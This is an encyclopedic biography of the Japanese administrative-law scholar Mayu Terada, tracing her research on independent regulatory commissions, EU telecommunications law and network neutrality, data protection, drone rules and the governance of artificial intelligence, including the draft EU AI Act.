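# Mayu Terada: career and work on administrative law and the regulation of technology

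## Legal training and first research on regulators, to 2013

Mayu Terada (寺田麻佑) is a Japanese scholar of administrative law and a professor at Hitotsubashi University's Graduate School of Social Data Science. She studies which public bodies should regulate fast-changing technology and how governments should organise those bodies. She first worked on telecommunications and broadcasting, and later on personal data, drones and artificial intelligence.

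Terada took her first law degree at Hitotsubashi University in March 2003 and a Juris Doctor, the professional degree of Japan's law schools, at Keio University in March 2006, according to her Hitotsubashi staff profile. She then returned to Hitotsubashi for the doctoral course, finished it in March 2012 and received a doctorate in law. Her thesis, *EUとドイツの情報通信法制の研究* (2012), is about information and communications law in the European Union and Germany and, according to its subtitle, how legal systems develop to keep up with technology.

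Her earliest research post, from April 2007 to March 2010, was as a research assistant at Hitotsubashi's law school, on a project about constitutional law and environmental protection. In 2009 and 2010 she also held a guest scholarship at the University of Kassel in Germany, with a public-law group that works on environmental and technology law together. That combination may have led her from environmental law to her thesis on German telecommunications.

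Terada then taught part-time, starting in September 2011 with constitutional law at Ryotokuji University and environmental law at Wako University. In April 2012 she began teaching introductory law part-time at Yokohama National University, and International Christian University (ICU), a liberal arts university in Tokyo, appointed her associate professor.

### Administrative law and the independent commission

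Administrative law governs how public authorities are organised, what powers they have, and how people can challenge their acts. It applies, for example, to a refused building permit or a broadcaster's licence. Terada works mostly on administrative organisation, the part of the field that covers the design of ministries, agencies and commissions and the links between them.

Ministries headed by one person run most of the Japanese state. Harada, in *電波監理委員会の意義・教訓* ("The significance and lessons of the Radio Regulatory Commission"), contrasts this type with the administrative commission, in which several members decide together. Such a commission exercises its own executive power with some independence from its parent ministry or office. An independent regulatory commission is a regulator of this kind, whose board decides without day-to-day direction from a minister. Some commissions also do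 some of the work of a parliament and a court by making binding rules and deciding disputes. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telecommunications and broadcasting in this way.

Japan has few such bodies at national level. The best known is the Fair Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. Japan also has many advisory councils, which can look similar because they too have several members, but a council gives an opinion and the minister decides. Harada notes that some statutes make the council's vote a condition of the decision, but even then the power to decide stays with the minister.

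### The Radio Regulatory Commission, 1950 to 1952

Japan once had a communications commission on the American model, which lasted two years and two months. After the war, the occupation authorities wanted to democratise NHK, the public broadcaster, which then had a monopoly. In October 1947, a memorandum from the occupation headquarters opened the way to private stations, and Japanese officials began to plan an agency for the airwaves and a commission for broadcasting. In June 1949, an American general, Back, recommended a single commission under the prime minister instead. The Radio Regulatory Commission started work on 1 June 1950.

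The prime minister appointed the commission's chair and six other members with the consent of both houses of the Diet, Japan's parliament. The commission licensed stations, set technical standards, supervised NHK and heard objections to its own decisions. It had about 3,458 staff, more than twice as many as any other commission, because it also monitored the airwaves and inspected equipment.

Harada is mainly interested in the commission's procedure. The commission had to hold a hearing before making an important rule or taking away a licence or comparable right, and whenever someone objected to one of its decisions. An examiner ran the hearing, then wrote a record and an opinion. The commission could base its decision only on those two documents, which the public could read along with the minutes of the commission's meetings. This was unusually open for its time, as Japan passed its general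 Administrative Procedure Act only in 1993 and its general disclosure law in 1999.

The hearings could be hard fought. In January 1952 the commission spent three days on the technical standard for black-and-white television. It proposed the American channel width of 6 megacycles. NHK and the manufacturers wanted 7, with colour television in mind. Only Nippon Television, a private applicant, backed the proposal. The commission adopted 6, heard objections over eight more days in April and May, and rejected them in June. At 11:40 p.m. on 31 July 1952, its last day, it voted four to one to give Nippon Television a provisional licence and put off the decision on NHK.

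By then the government had been trying to shrink the commissions for years. In April 1950, weeks before this one opened, an official council warned that a commission's independence had to fit with cabinet government, and that commissions should not handle policy for which the cabinet was responsible. In May 1951 the head of the occupation, General Ridgway, allowed Japan to revise the rules the occupation had introduced. An advisory committee then recommended abolishing commissions in principle, except for work that required cautious, neutral judgment on matters others brought to them. It considered commissions bloated and inefficient, with nobody clearly responsible, and unnecessary in Japanese conditions.

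An upper house committee tied on both a proposal to keep the Radio Regulatory Commission and a proposal to abolish it, and the chair decided for abolition. The commission's powers passed to the Ministry of Posts, and in 2001 to what is now the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. An advisory council took over the hearings.

The idea returned in 1997, when a government reform council proposed a communications and broadcasting commission. The Democratic Party of Japan also promised a "Japanese FCC" before it won the 2009 election, but neither commission was created. Harada warns against copying the American model in haste and points to South Korea, which set up a merged commission in 2008. The South Korean president appoints all five members, and the president's side gets a majority. Harada's warning deserves somewhat less weight because he worked at the ministry's own research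 institute, and the ministry would lose power to a commission. However, he writes in his own name, and his praise for the old hearings does little to help the ministry's case.

### The project on US telecommunications law

Terada took up the question in her first year at ICU, with a project whose English title is "Study of Telecommunication Law in the United States". KAKENHI, Japan's main public research grant program, funded it with 3.12 million yen from 31 August 2012 to 31 March 2014, according to *米国情報通信法制の研究*, the project's entry in the KAKEN database. This was the first of four grants that KAKEN lists with her as principal investigator.

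Her starting point was that Japanese law regulated telecommunications and broadcasting under separate statutes, while video over broadband and television on mobile phones were blurring the line between them. The government had first planned to merge nine statutes into one information and communications law. It ended up with four, arranged by layer: transmission facilities, transmission services and content. Terada (2014), in *米国情報通信法制の研究*, the project's final report, criticised the debate behind this change. She wrote that almost every participant was either a company with a stake or a member of a government council, and that the layered model had not had enough comparative study. So she asked what kind of body should regulate the converged sector, and with what methods.

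She worked on the comparison largely by talking to people. In late 2012 she held three research meetings at the University of California, Berkeley, with Jōji Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo. In December she brought Michael Marcus, a former FCC official, to ICU for a public lecture and a discussion of how Japan should organise its regulator. She did research at the Library of Congress in March 2013. In July she extended the American project to Germany, lecturing at Kassel on Japanese regulators and interviewing a professor there and a legal adviser to the media authority of the state of Hesse.

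In February 2013 she gave a talk on a court case about international broadcasting. The communications minister had ordered NHK to carry it out, and viewers said that having to receive the broadcasts caused them distress. In 1950 the power to give NHK such orders had belonged to the Radio Regulatory Commission rather than to a minister.

In considering methods, the project had to deal with the difference between hard law, which is binding statutes and regulations backed by enforcement, and soft law, which is guidelines, codes and principles that steer conduct without legal penalties of their own. At a symposium that Terada held at ICU in November 2013, Shishido explained that the Japanese internet was governed by both. A statute limits the liability of a provider that takes material down, and sets out how a victim can learn who posted it. The industry supplemented that statute with its own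 guidelines on defamation, privacy and illegal content. Broadcasters likewise had a self-regulatory body, the Broadcasting Ethics and Program Improvement Organization, with a committee for people whom a programme had wronged. Shishido doubted that such arrangements would work on foreign companies. This is a real weakness, because soft law depends on the willingness of the people it addresses to comply, and by 2013 Facebook, Twitter and YouTube already had a large presence online.

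One of Terada's two main conclusions about the regulator concerns transparency. In her report on the first year, she observes that Japanese discussion of the regulator had always centred on advisory councils, which she considers a fundamental difference from the United States. She attributes the FCC's transparency to court review of its decisions. She expected any more independent Japanese body to have a different structure, so its designers would have to decide how to make it transparent, but she does not say how. One answer is for the body to hold its own hearings and publish its records, which gave the commission of 1950 much of its openness. Court review also raises the question of how far judges should second-guess a specialist body on the facts. Terada wrote a reference entry, due out in 2014, on the substantial evidence rule, under which a court accepts a commission's findings of fact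 if there is substantial evidence for them.

The other conclusion concerns the Constitution. In her Japanese summary of the project, she says that anyone who wants a more independent regulator must examine the constitutional problems carefully. She goes further in the English summary, writing that the Constitution "is seen as implicitly forbidding independent regulatory organizations".

She cites no constitutional articles for this. The debate usually concerns two, as Kanzaki explains in *行政委員会の意思決定* ("Decision-making in administrative commissions"). Article 65 vests executive power in the Cabinet, and Article 66, paragraph 3, makes the Cabinet collectively responsible to the Diet for how it uses that power. If a commission can refuse a broadcaster a licence and no minister can direct it, some executive power lies outside the Cabinet's control, and it is hard to see how the Diet could hold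 the Cabinet to account for the refusal. Harada recounts that the Ministry of Posts opposed the 1997 proposal on related grounds, arguing that a commission is an exception in a parliamentary system built on ministers, unlike in the American system.

Practice in Japan fits the milder Japanese wording better. In September 2012, within weeks of the start of Terada's project, Japan set up a new commission, the Nuclear Regulation Authority. Kimizuka (2022), in *独立行政機関（委員会）の合憲性* ("The constitutionality of independent administrative commissions"), finds that the commissions created in this century provoked little constitutional argument. Sogabe, in *公正取引委員会の合憲性について* ("On the constitutionality of the Fair Trade Commission"), writes that the commission's legality is no longer actively debated.

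Sogabe records one exception, the constitutional scholar Makoto Ōishi, who thinks the doubt remains because the Fair Trade Commission's orders can shape industrial and economic policy. This is the objection that matters for telecommunications, because a body that allocates frequencies and sets the terms of competition between networks is often making industrial policy. The ministry said in 1997 that the sector needed strategic decisions unsuited to a commission independent of the Cabinet. The 1950 commission had some protection against this objection, since the prime minister appointed its members with the Diet's consent, and it reported its decisions to the prime minister and its work to the Diet every year, but it was still abolished in 1952.

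## Telecommunications, data protection, drones and public appointments, 2013 to 2018

After the American project ended in March 2014, Terada turned to European law. Her next grant, from 2014 to 2016, had the English title "Study of EU Telecommunication Law" and a subtitle about independent government organisations, according to KAKEN's *TERADA Mayu*. Another grant, from 2017 to 2019, was for work on EU telecommunications law and administrative organisation.

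Europe was a good place to test the Ministry of Posts' 1997 objection that independent commissions suit the American system but not a parliamentary one. Most EU countries, like Japan, have cabinets that answer to a parliament, but EU law forbids their telecommunications regulators from taking government instructions when they regulate the market.

### BEREC and the 2017 book

BEREC, the Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications, brings together the heads of the EU's national telecommunications regulators. The EU created it in 2009 to replace a looser advisory group. The European Commission had wanted a stronger European authority, but the member states and the European Parliament would not accept one.

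BEREC works through opinions and guidelines, and cannot license or fine operators. For example, if a national regulator plans to impose a duty on a dominant phone company and the Commission has serious doubts about the plan, BEREC gives an opinion on whether those doubts are justified. The national regulator makes the final decision, but it must give reasons if it rejects the Commission's recommendation.

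Terada wrote about BEREC with the lawyer Yoichiro Itakura in 2015, and BEREC is central to her first book, *EUとドイツの情報通信法制* ("Information and communications law in the EU and Germany"). Keiso Shobo published the book in January 2017, under nearly the same title as her 2012 thesis. In it, Terada asks what methods a state should use to regulate a field where the technology changes daily.

According to ICU's *Double awards to Associate Professor Mayu Terada for her book and article* (2018), Terada presents the reorganised BEREC as an example of flexible liaison, one option for designing administrative organisations. She also covers Germany's telecommunications administration and legislation, and closes by discussing the need for markets, including Japan's, to become more international and for their rules to become more alike.

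A liaison body needs few powers of its own, which makes it attractive to a country that finds independent commissions constitutionally awkward. But BEREC coordinates regulators that are already independent. In Japan the communications ministry is the regulator, so a Japanese BEREC for telecommunications would have no independent regulators to coordinate. Liaison fits better where several Japanese authorities are responsible for the same subject.

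In a November 2017 article, Terada asked who should be liable when someone breaks the law over a shared wireless network and nobody can identify the user. She found that the network's provider might have to pay damages under Japanese law. As a guide, she pointed to EU rules and German debates that draw on the idea of the cheapest cost avoider, which places the loss on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. A café, for instance, can easily set a password but can hardly monitor what each customer does online.

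### Network neutrality

Network neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, whoever sends it and whatever it contains. A phone company would breach this principle by slowing down a video-call app that competed with its own calls. The American law professor Tim Wu proposed the term in 2003.

After the Dutch operator KPN announced plans for special charges on WhatsApp and Skype, the Netherlands banned blocking, slowing and price discrimination in 2011, according to a Japanese communications ministry timeline. Slovenia passed its own law in 2013, and the EU adopted a regulation for all member states in 2015.

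The central provision is Article 3, which Terada translated in full in a 2021 article. It gives users the right to access and distribute any lawful content, and to use and offer any lawful service, wherever they are. A contract about price, data volume or speed may not limit that right. Providers must treat all traffic equally, but they may manage it if their measures are transparent, proportionate and non-discriminatory. These measures must be based on technical differences between kinds of traffic, not on commercial interest. Providers may block or slow particular content only to obey the law, protect the network's security, or deal with exceptional or temporary congestion.

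Article 3 also lets providers sell services that need a guaranteed quality, but only if the network has spare capacity and the services do not replace ordinary internet access or make it worse.

Words such as "proportionate" in the binding regulation leave much to decide. The regulation required national regulators to enforce the rules and BEREC, a specialist body, to write guidelines for them, which it published in August 2016. Terada and Itakura (2017), in *EUにおけるオープン・インターネット政策とBERECの役割からみる日本への示唆*, looked for lessons for Japan in BEREC's role.

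The hardest case was zero-rating, in which a provider does not count the data used by certain apps towards a customer's allowance. Customers like it, but it steers them towards the chosen apps. In March 2019 Terada gave a ministry research group the example of LINE Mobile, a Japanese provider that launched in September 2016 and did not charge for data used on LINE, Twitter and Facebook. She reported the criticism that zero-rating could reduce the diversity of information and harm democratic participation. The EU regulation did not ban zero-rating outright, and BEREC's guidelines set out how to judge each offer.

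Terada's article on the subject appeared in the journal *Nextcom* in March 2017 and became a chapter of her 2020 book. She reviewed the Japanese debate, analysed the EU regulation and BEREC's guidelines, and considered what Japan could learn from them.

She set out her own position most fully in the 2021 article, arguing that neutrality matters but that countries may protect it in different ways. Japan's Constitution and its Telecommunications Business Act strictly protect the secrecy of communications, and the Act also forbids unfair discrimination between users. These rules make it hard for Japanese operators to sort or block traffic at all, and neutrality had caused less trouble in Japan than elsewhere. She also thought that Japan should not cling to its existing principles, and should promote in international discussions the parts of its system that work.

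The argument from secrecy explains why Japanese operators rarely block traffic, but it did not prevent zero-rating, even though a provider has to identify which app the data belong to before it can exclude them from the bill. Yuka Kakinuma, a consumer adviser, raised this concern at a ministry meeting in October 2018.

The United States took the opposite approach. The FCC adopted strict net neutrality rules in 2015 and voted to repeal them in December 2017. Terada observed in 2019 that the repeal had not made internet access drastically more expensive for Americans. This weakens the most alarming predictions, but her main concern was whether people can reach information freely, and price is a poor measure of that.

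### The Personal Information Protection Commission

While Terada was studying regulators abroad, Japan was setting up a new independent commission. In January 2014 the government established the Specific Personal Information Protection Commission to supervise the use of My Number, the identification number that Japan was about to give every resident. The Diet amended the data protection act in 2015, and in January 2016 the body became the Personal Information Protection Commission, with a much wider remit. The prime minister appoints its chair and eight members with the consent of both houses, much as with the radio commission of 1950, and they exercise their powers independently.

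Until the commission took over these powers in May 2017, each ministry supervised personal data in its own industries. A company active in several industries could therefore have several supervisors, and a company in a new line of business might have no obvious supervisor.

Terada's KAKEN record lists a series of papers that she and Itakura wrote about the commission as it changed. In 2015 they examined the legal position of the My Number body as an administrative commission and compared its functions with those of similar bodies abroad. In 2016 they examined the functions and powers of its successor, and what remained for the Consumer Affairs Agency, which had been in charge of the data protection act. The papers are about seven pages long, and most appeared as technical reports of a computing society, which brought a question of administrative law to people who build information systems.

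The new commission had modest powers. It could demand reports, inspect premises, and issue recommendations and orders. It could not impose fines itself, though a company that ignored an order risked a criminal penalty. It could check how government bodies handled My Number data, but it did not supervise most of the state's other files.

An independent commission is easier to justify for data protection than for telecommunications, because the data protection commission mostly applies a statute to particular organisations. This is close to the cautious, neutral judgment for which even the advisers of 1951 would have kept commissions. But the 2015 amendment also required the commission to consider that the use of personal data can create new industries. A commission with that duty has to make some economic policy, so Ōishi's objection to the Fair Trade Commission could apply to it too.

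The independence of Japan's commission also gained practical value for Japanese companies in May 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply. The GDPR allows personal data to flow to a foreign country without extra safeguards if the European Commission finds that country's protection adequate, and an effective independent supervisor is part of the test. That year, Terada and Itakura wrote about how Japan organised supervision and enforcement with this test in view.

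### Drones and "drone highways"

Terada began studying drones through her work on aviation. From 2013 to 2016, she took part in a civil service reform project led by Takashi Nishio at ICU, for which she wrote about privatising air traffic control and airports.

In April 2015, staff found a drone carrying slightly radioactive sand on the roof of the prime minister's office. Japanese aviation law then had very few rules for small unmanned aircraft. The Diet amended the Civil Aeronautics Act that September, and the new rules took effect in December.

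The rules covered unmanned aircraft of 200 grams or more. Operators needed the transport minister's permission to fly 150 metres or more above the ground, near airports, or over densely populated districts. Everywhere, they had to fly by day, keep the drone in sight and stay 30 metres away from other people and their property. They could not fly over events, carry dangerous goods or drop anything. The minister could approve exceptions.

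Terada explained the amendment in 2016 in *法学教室*, a law magazine that many students read. In August that year, she spoke about drone law to a subcommittee of the national strategic special zone in Chiba. Such zones relax some national rules within one area, and Chiba City wanted to test drone deliveries. In 2017, she published a refereed article comparing Japan's drone rules with those of other countries.

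The amendment dealt with safety and left other matters to other authorities. A separate 2016 statute banned flights over places such as the Diet and nuclear plants, and the police enforced it. The communications ministry managed the radio frequencies that drones use and issued guidelines, a form of soft law, on posting drone footage online. A delivery company could therefore face three authorities for one flight, and a liaison body modelled on BEREC would have a role here.

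Her 2018 article *ドローンハイウェイに関する法的考察* is about the law of "drone highways", fixed routes that many drones could use. The power company TEPCO and the map publisher Zenrin had proposed such routes above power lines in 2017. Rules written for single flights leave some questions about fixed routes unsettled. Under the Civil Code, a landowner's rights extend above the land within limits set by law, so whoever runs a low route may need the agreement of the owners underneath. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a public authority or the company running the route should keep the drones apart, as controllers do for aircraft. Terada had already studied a similar question in air traffic control.

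That year she also wrote with Koichi Hori, an AI researcher, and two others about how the legal design of drone swarms could include measures to reduce risk.

### The prizes of 2018

ICU announced in June 2018 that Terada had won two prizes. KDDI Research, the research institute of the telecommunications company KDDI, gave her the Nextcom Thesis Award for the network neutrality article. The award is meant to encourage young researchers who study telecommunications systems and policy. The Telecommunications Advancement Foundation gave her book the encouragement prize of its 33rd Telecom Social Science Award, which recognizes outstanding social science books and articles on telecommunications. ICU outlines both works but does not give the judges' reasons.

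KDDI Research also publishes *Nextcom*, and the book came out in the institute's own series, so the foundation's prize is better evidence of how people outside the institute rated her work.

### Public appointments

Terada took up her first public appointment in February 2013, during her first year at ICU, when she joined the commission that monitors public bidding at the Cabinet Secretariat and the Cabinet Office. The commission's outside members examine contracts that these offices have awarded and check that the bidding was fair.

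In April 2013 she joined Tokyo's review body on information disclosure and personal data. People can appeal when the metropolitan government refuses to release a document or to show them the data it holds about them, and the government asks this body for an opinion before it rules. In May 2015 she became a member of the Japanese Law Translation Council at the Ministry of Justice, which advises on translating Japanese statutes into foreign languages, including which laws to translate first and how to keep legal terms consistent.

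These dates come from her Hitotsubashi profile. It lists the Tokyo and translation seats as current, but it also lists her old post at ICU as current, so it is weak evidence that she still holds either seat.

In October 2018 the communications ministry opened a study group on network neutrality, with Terada as one of its ten members. The ministry asked the group to consider how to share the use and cost of networks fairly, how rules should apply to new business models, and what providers should tell their customers. At the first meeting, Terada introduced herself as someone who had studied BEREC. She said that neutrality was ultimately about guaranteeing people's access to the internet, and therefore about free speech and access to information. She left open whether Japan should regulate, and wanted the group to look closely at Europe and the United States first.

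The group's draft interim report of February 2019 proposed a less strict approach than the EU's, with no general ban on zero-rating. The ministry would publish guidance with examples of breaches and deal with problems under existing law after they occurred. Industry, consumers and officials would agree on the detailed rules together. Terada considers this early coordination the distinctive feature of the Japanese approach and a way to make the rules effective.

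This approach also gives participants a lot of influence. Terada, who had criticised the narrow circle behind the earlier Japanese reforms, was now an insider herself. She was not among the eight listed members of the ministry's later working group on neutrality.

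## From telecommunications to artificial intelligence, 2017 to 2022

In January 2020 Keiso Shobo published Terada's second book, *先端技術と規制の公法学* ("Advanced technology, regulation and public law"). In it, Terada argues that a state cannot choose a method of regulation separately from the body that will apply it, whether that body is a ministry, a commission or a private self-regulatory organisation. If technology changes which methods work, the state must be ready to redesign the bodies too.

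For example, a government that relies on guidelines needs a body that companies will listen to and that can revise the guidelines within months. An advisory council could write such guidelines, but it could not impose fines, which require investigators, fair hearings and decisions that courts will uphold.

Terada had worked towards this thesis for several years. Her KAKEN record lists a 2016 article on regulatory methods and administrative organisation in telecommunications. In 2018 she published a 43-page article, *先端技術と規制* ("Advanced technology and regulation"), which extended the same two subjects to advanced technology in general. In October 2019 she spoke to the Japan Public Law Association about how AI was changing the field.

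Terada describes public law as limiting official power and so protecting freedoms that governments tend to infringe. Large online platforms are a problem for it because they also hold considerable power and operate across borders. She adds that the problem extends beyond Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, and cites the Japanese job site Rikunabi. In August 2019 it came out that the site's operator had been selling employers predictions of how likely individual students were to turn down a job offer. The Personal Information Protection Commission and the labour authorities each took action under their own statutes.

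### The case for new regulators

The book has a general part on regulators, expertise and AI, and a second part on particular subjects, including radio spectrum, platforms, drones and smart cities. In the general part, Terada gives several reasons why an ordinary ministry may be the wrong regulator for communications. The work can demand expertise that ministries under the Cabinet lack. Broadcasting rules affect free expression and the democratic process, so the regulator should be politically neutral. The regulator also has to coordinate many companies and services, and should do so transparently.

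Terada draws on German youth protection law, which uses co-regulation, in which a private body does the routine checking and a public body supervises it. A commercial channel that wants to show a violent film in the early evening can submit it to a self-regulatory body that broadcasters fund. The examiners must be independent and qualified, or the body can lose its official recognition. If they clear the film and the channel keeps to their conditions, the public Commission for the Protection of Minors in the Media can intervene only if the examiners exceeded the discretion the law gives them. The commission's members take no instructions from ministers.

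Japan has the private part of this system, the Broadcasting Ethics and Program Improvement Organization, but the public authority behind it is the communications minister, who also licenses the stations. Giving the organisation more work would therefore not reproduce the German method, because broadcasters would still ultimately answer to a politician. Japan would also need an independent public body, a possibility Terada raises through the German example.

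This supports her thesis, though it is a favourable case. German constitutional law already requires broadcasting to be independent of the state, and the commission mostly judges individual programmes. A regulator for AI would have to deal with many industries and a good deal of economic policy.

Terada proposes administrative commissions as one way to bring expertise into government, but says they will work only if civil servants also become more expert. That condition is hard to meet in Japan, where officials usually change posts every few years and a new commission has to borrow much of its staff from ministries.

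She also wants an independent body that can monitor how information circulates and how the administration makes decisions. She argues that Japan should consider this now, while the government is still starting to use AI. The Diet introduced part of this oversight in 2021, when it put ministries' handling of personal data under the Personal Information Protection Commission from April 2022. The commission can inspect ministries and make recommendations, but it cannot give them orders.

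In her conclusion, Terada calls for supervisory bodies and for flexible changes to existing organisations. She leaves open which fields need a new body and how the government should set one up. She wants the Diet to debate the basic policy, because regulation may affect Japan's level of technology and, through it, people's daily lives.

Flexibility can conflict with independence, because a regulator has a reason to avoid annoying a government that can easily reorganise it. A debate in the Diet gives some protection, but the Diet abolished the Radio Regulatory Commission in just such a reorganisation.

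### Soft law and decisions for people

Terada recommends that the state regulate AI mainly through soft law, such as guidelines and principles, while it works out which matters are suitable for legislation.

In *AI とガバナンス(規制)の枠組み* ("A framework of AI and governance"), Terada (2019) writes that Japan needs rules for a transitional period in which AI gradually changes how society works, and that rules for a society full of AI can wait. In fields where AI cannot quickly replace the existing system but may do so later, she thinks the rules should leave room for change. She also wants regulation to keep AI from taking over fields where people should remain responsible even in the future.

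In the book she connects this second group to the Constitution, arguing that people must keep making some decisions so that AI does not damage their existing rights. Criminal sentencing is an obvious candidate.

A task can be reserved for people because it is difficult for AI or because a person should be responsible for the outcome. Which tasks are difficult for AI has changed a great deal since 2019, so a rule based on difficulty would need constant revision. A rule based on responsibility should last longer, because people may want a judge to answer for a criminal sentence however capable the software is.

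In another article that year, *Administrative Organizations and the Development of Advanced Technology*, Terada (2019) compared how the EU and Japan govern large platforms, looking at soft law and at approaches that mix it with binding rules. She was firmer here about the regulator, concluding that the development of AI and big data would make an independent one necessary. In the book, published six months later, she asks lawmakers to seriously consider whether such bodies are needed and how to design them.

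The recommendations for soft law and an independent regulator can be compatible, because the regulator could begin by monitoring companies and writing guidelines, and take on binding powers later. But creating the regulator requires a statute, even if it starts without binding powers.

Japan adopted a mixed approach to platforms but did not create a new independent regulator. Under a 2020 statute, the largest online marketplaces and app stores must disclose their terms to the businesses that use them and report to the economy minister every year. The minister assesses the reports, publishes the results, and can ask the Fair Trade Commission to act if a platform seems to be breaking competition law.

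### Air traffic control and regulatory sandboxes

Terada's main example of work that AI cannot easily take over is air traffic control. She surveyed other countries' moves towards automating it in a refereed article in 2019, and also discusses the subject in the book. She concluded that the special nature of the work made it hard to hand over entirely to AI at that stage, and set out the remaining legal problems.

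A near-collision over Japan in January 2001 illustrates one such problem. A controller confused two airliners and told the wrong one to descend. That plane's collision-avoidance system instructed the crew to climb, but the captain followed the controller. About 100 people were hurt in the last-second manoeuvre, and in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of two controllers. If software had given the controller's instruction, there might have been no individual to convict. Lawmakers would have to decide in advance whether the state or the software's maker should be responsible for such a mistake, and whether a pilot may disregard the software.

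She is more eager to see new technology used in rural areas. Many Japanese municipalities are losing population, and she argues that they should first consider how technology could help them, for example through drone deliveries to remote villages or self-driving vehicles. This could reduce the burden on local government and help it keep working.

Officials need evidence about such uses before they can write good rules for them. One way to get it is a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that lets people try a new technology under supervision, with some rules relaxed for a limited time. Terada published a 45-page article on the subject in 2019, *特区と法* ("Special zones and the law"), in a journal on local government. She also gave a workshop talk on "experimental laws", statutes that lawmakers pass on trial and then evaluate.

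Japan had created a national sandbox by statute in 2018. A company proposes a trial with a limited number of participants and a fixed end date. An expert committee gives an opinion, and the ministers responsible for the business and for the relevant rules decide whether to approve the trial. The scheme introduced a new method of regulation but left the decision with existing ministers, including the one whose rules the trial might show to be out of date. This is a weakness if, as Terada holds, method and organisation belong together.

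Special zones also carry the risk that an exception for one place will in practice benefit only one applicant. In 2017 opponents accused the government of favouring Kake Gakuen, an organisation run by a friend of Prime Minister Abe, by permitting it to open a veterinary school in a special zone. A sandbox could raise similar suspicions if officials do not publish the reasons for their decisions and the results of the trials.

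### Civil servants and political control

The Kake Gakuen affair also drew attention to how much influence the prime minister's office had over civil servants. Terada wrote about bureaucracy and political authority in *The Changing Nature of Bureaucracy and Governing Structure in Japan*, a refereed article published in the *Washington International Law Journal* in 2019. The article came out of a June 2018 workshop at Academia Sinica in Taipei, where she approached the subject through the public law of administrative organisation.

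The workshop was about populism and "executive primacy". One of its papers, *Executive Primacy, Populism, and Public Law* (Cane, 2019), defines executive primacy as a situation in which the executive controls the legislature and the courts more than they control it.

Japan's ministries had long run much of the country's policy and managed their own officials' careers. The government reorganised them in 2001, the Democratic Party of Japan sought tighter political control over them in 2009, and in 2014 a new Cabinet Bureau of Personnel Affairs centralised control over senior appointments.

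The Tokyo Foundation, a policy institute, credits the reforms with many benefits, since heavy regulation by the bureaucracy had stifled competition and innovation. But it warns that senior officials may now give up their professional integrity to please those in power.

This strengthens the case for independent commissions in technical fields. An official whose next post depends on the prime minister's office has a reason to withhold unwelcome advice, while a commission member with a fixed term risks less by giving it. The protection is weaker for commission staff who expect to return to a ministry. However, the reformers complained that officials had become too resistant to political direction, and a badly designed commission could bring that problem back.

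### The European project and stays in Saarland

ICU promoted Terada to senior associate professor, a rank that KAKEN lists from fiscal 2019. She held visiting fellowships at Saarland University in Germany in 2018 and 2019. At a workshop there in September 2018, she gave one talk comparing Japanese and German drone rules and another on how to build flexible coordinating bodies for new technologies.

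From 2017 to 2019, Terada worked on a project with 3.2 million yen in direct grant funding. Her previous EU project had not covered AI or connected devices, and Britain's vote to leave the EU in June 2016 had raised new questions about the reach of EU law. The GDPR could also apply to companies in Japan.

Terada again did much of the research by bringing people together. In December 2018 she invited Peter Leyland, a public law professor at SOAS in London, who lectured in Japan on British tribunals, Brexit and the limits of judicial review. In autumn 2019 Alexander Roßnagel came from the University of Kassel, where Terada had been a guest scholar, for meetings in Tokyo and Kyoto on the GDPR and platforms. Participants also discussed the independence of Japan's data protection supervisor.

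Terada concluded in her final report that Japan could adopt features of the EU's independent supervisory bodies and of its practical approach to enforcement, both in data protection and in information and communications law as a whole.

In data protection, Japan had a commercial reason to follow this advice, because the European Commission had found Japan's protection adequate in January 2019. Japan had no similar incentive to create an independent telecommunications regulator. Terada had written in 2014 that the Constitution was seen as implicitly forbidding such bodies, and her report on the EU project does not return to that problem. The European examples show that independent regulators can work alongside cabinet government, but they cannot show whether Japan's Constitution allows such regulators.

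### The draft EU AI Act and the Council of Europe

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission published its draft of the EU AI Act. Within six weeks, Terada and Itakura (2021) analysed it for a Japanese computing society in *EUにおける2021年AI利用規則案にみるAIリスクと法規制の枠組み* ("The draft EU rules on AI and their framework for risk and regulation"). They expected the draft to become the world's first comprehensive law on AI, and considered how it classified risks and what it would mean for Japan. Both also worked with the AI research centre of RIKEN, a national research institute.

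The draft divided AI into four levels of risk. It banned a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring by public authorities. High-risk systems, including software for choosing job applicants, had to meet requirements such as data quality and human oversight. For some other systems, such as chatbots, the main duty was to tell people they were dealing with a machine. The rest faced no new duties. Fines could reach 30 million euros or 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

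Terada and Itakura say that recruitment software with facial recognition, for example, would need a regulator's approval in advance. The draft was less strict than that. Makers of recruitment software could generally check their own products against the requirements. Systems that identify people remotely by their faces might need an outside assessor, but this could be a private organisation. Companies would therefore do much of the checking before sale, which makes the quality of the public supervisors who oversee them more important.

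Each EU country would choose its own supervisors, and a European Artificial Intelligence Board would bring them together, much as BEREC does for telecommunications. The draft required the supervisors to be objective and impartial but did not demand the complete independence that the GDPR requires of data protection authorities. The EU's proposal for AI was therefore weaker than the independent supervision Terada had recommended to Japan.

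The rules would also apply to Japanese companies that sold AI systems in the EU. In *欧州AI規制法案に対する意見* (2021), Japan's main business federation, Keidanren, supported the aim of trustworthy AI but objected that the definitions of banned and high-risk AI were vague. It warned that this could discourage investment in Europe and hold back young AI companies. It asked for guidelines before the rules took effect, continuing dialogue that included industry outside the EU, and a flexible way to revise the rules.

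These requests are reasonable, and they support Terada's view that organisation matters, because a body has to write the guidelines and decide whom to consult. But if the regulated companies have too much say in that body, it becomes less independent.

Japan decided against binding rules at this stage. The government considered them unsuited to conditions there, according to 知財ぷりずむ's *知財法務の勘所Ｑ＆Ａ（第52回）* (2021), a legal column in an intellectual property magazine. In July 2021 the economy ministry instead published governance guidelines for companies. This approach was close to the one Terada had recommended for the transitional period, but a ministry was in charge.

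Later in 2021 she and Itakura wrote a short paper on a Council of Europe committee's proposals for the democratic control of AI. The council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, with Japan as an observer. It had set up the committee, known as CAHAI, in 2019 to examine whether Europe needed a legal framework for AI based on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The draft AI Act mostly regulated AI systems as products. CAHAI started from governments' duties to their citizens, which is closer to Terada's argument that elected representatives should debate the basic policy on AI.

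In 2022 Terada gave a talk on the sandboxes in the draft AI Act and their use in forming new rules. The draft let national authorities supervise trials of AI systems before companies put them on the market, but companies remained liable for any harm to others during a trial.

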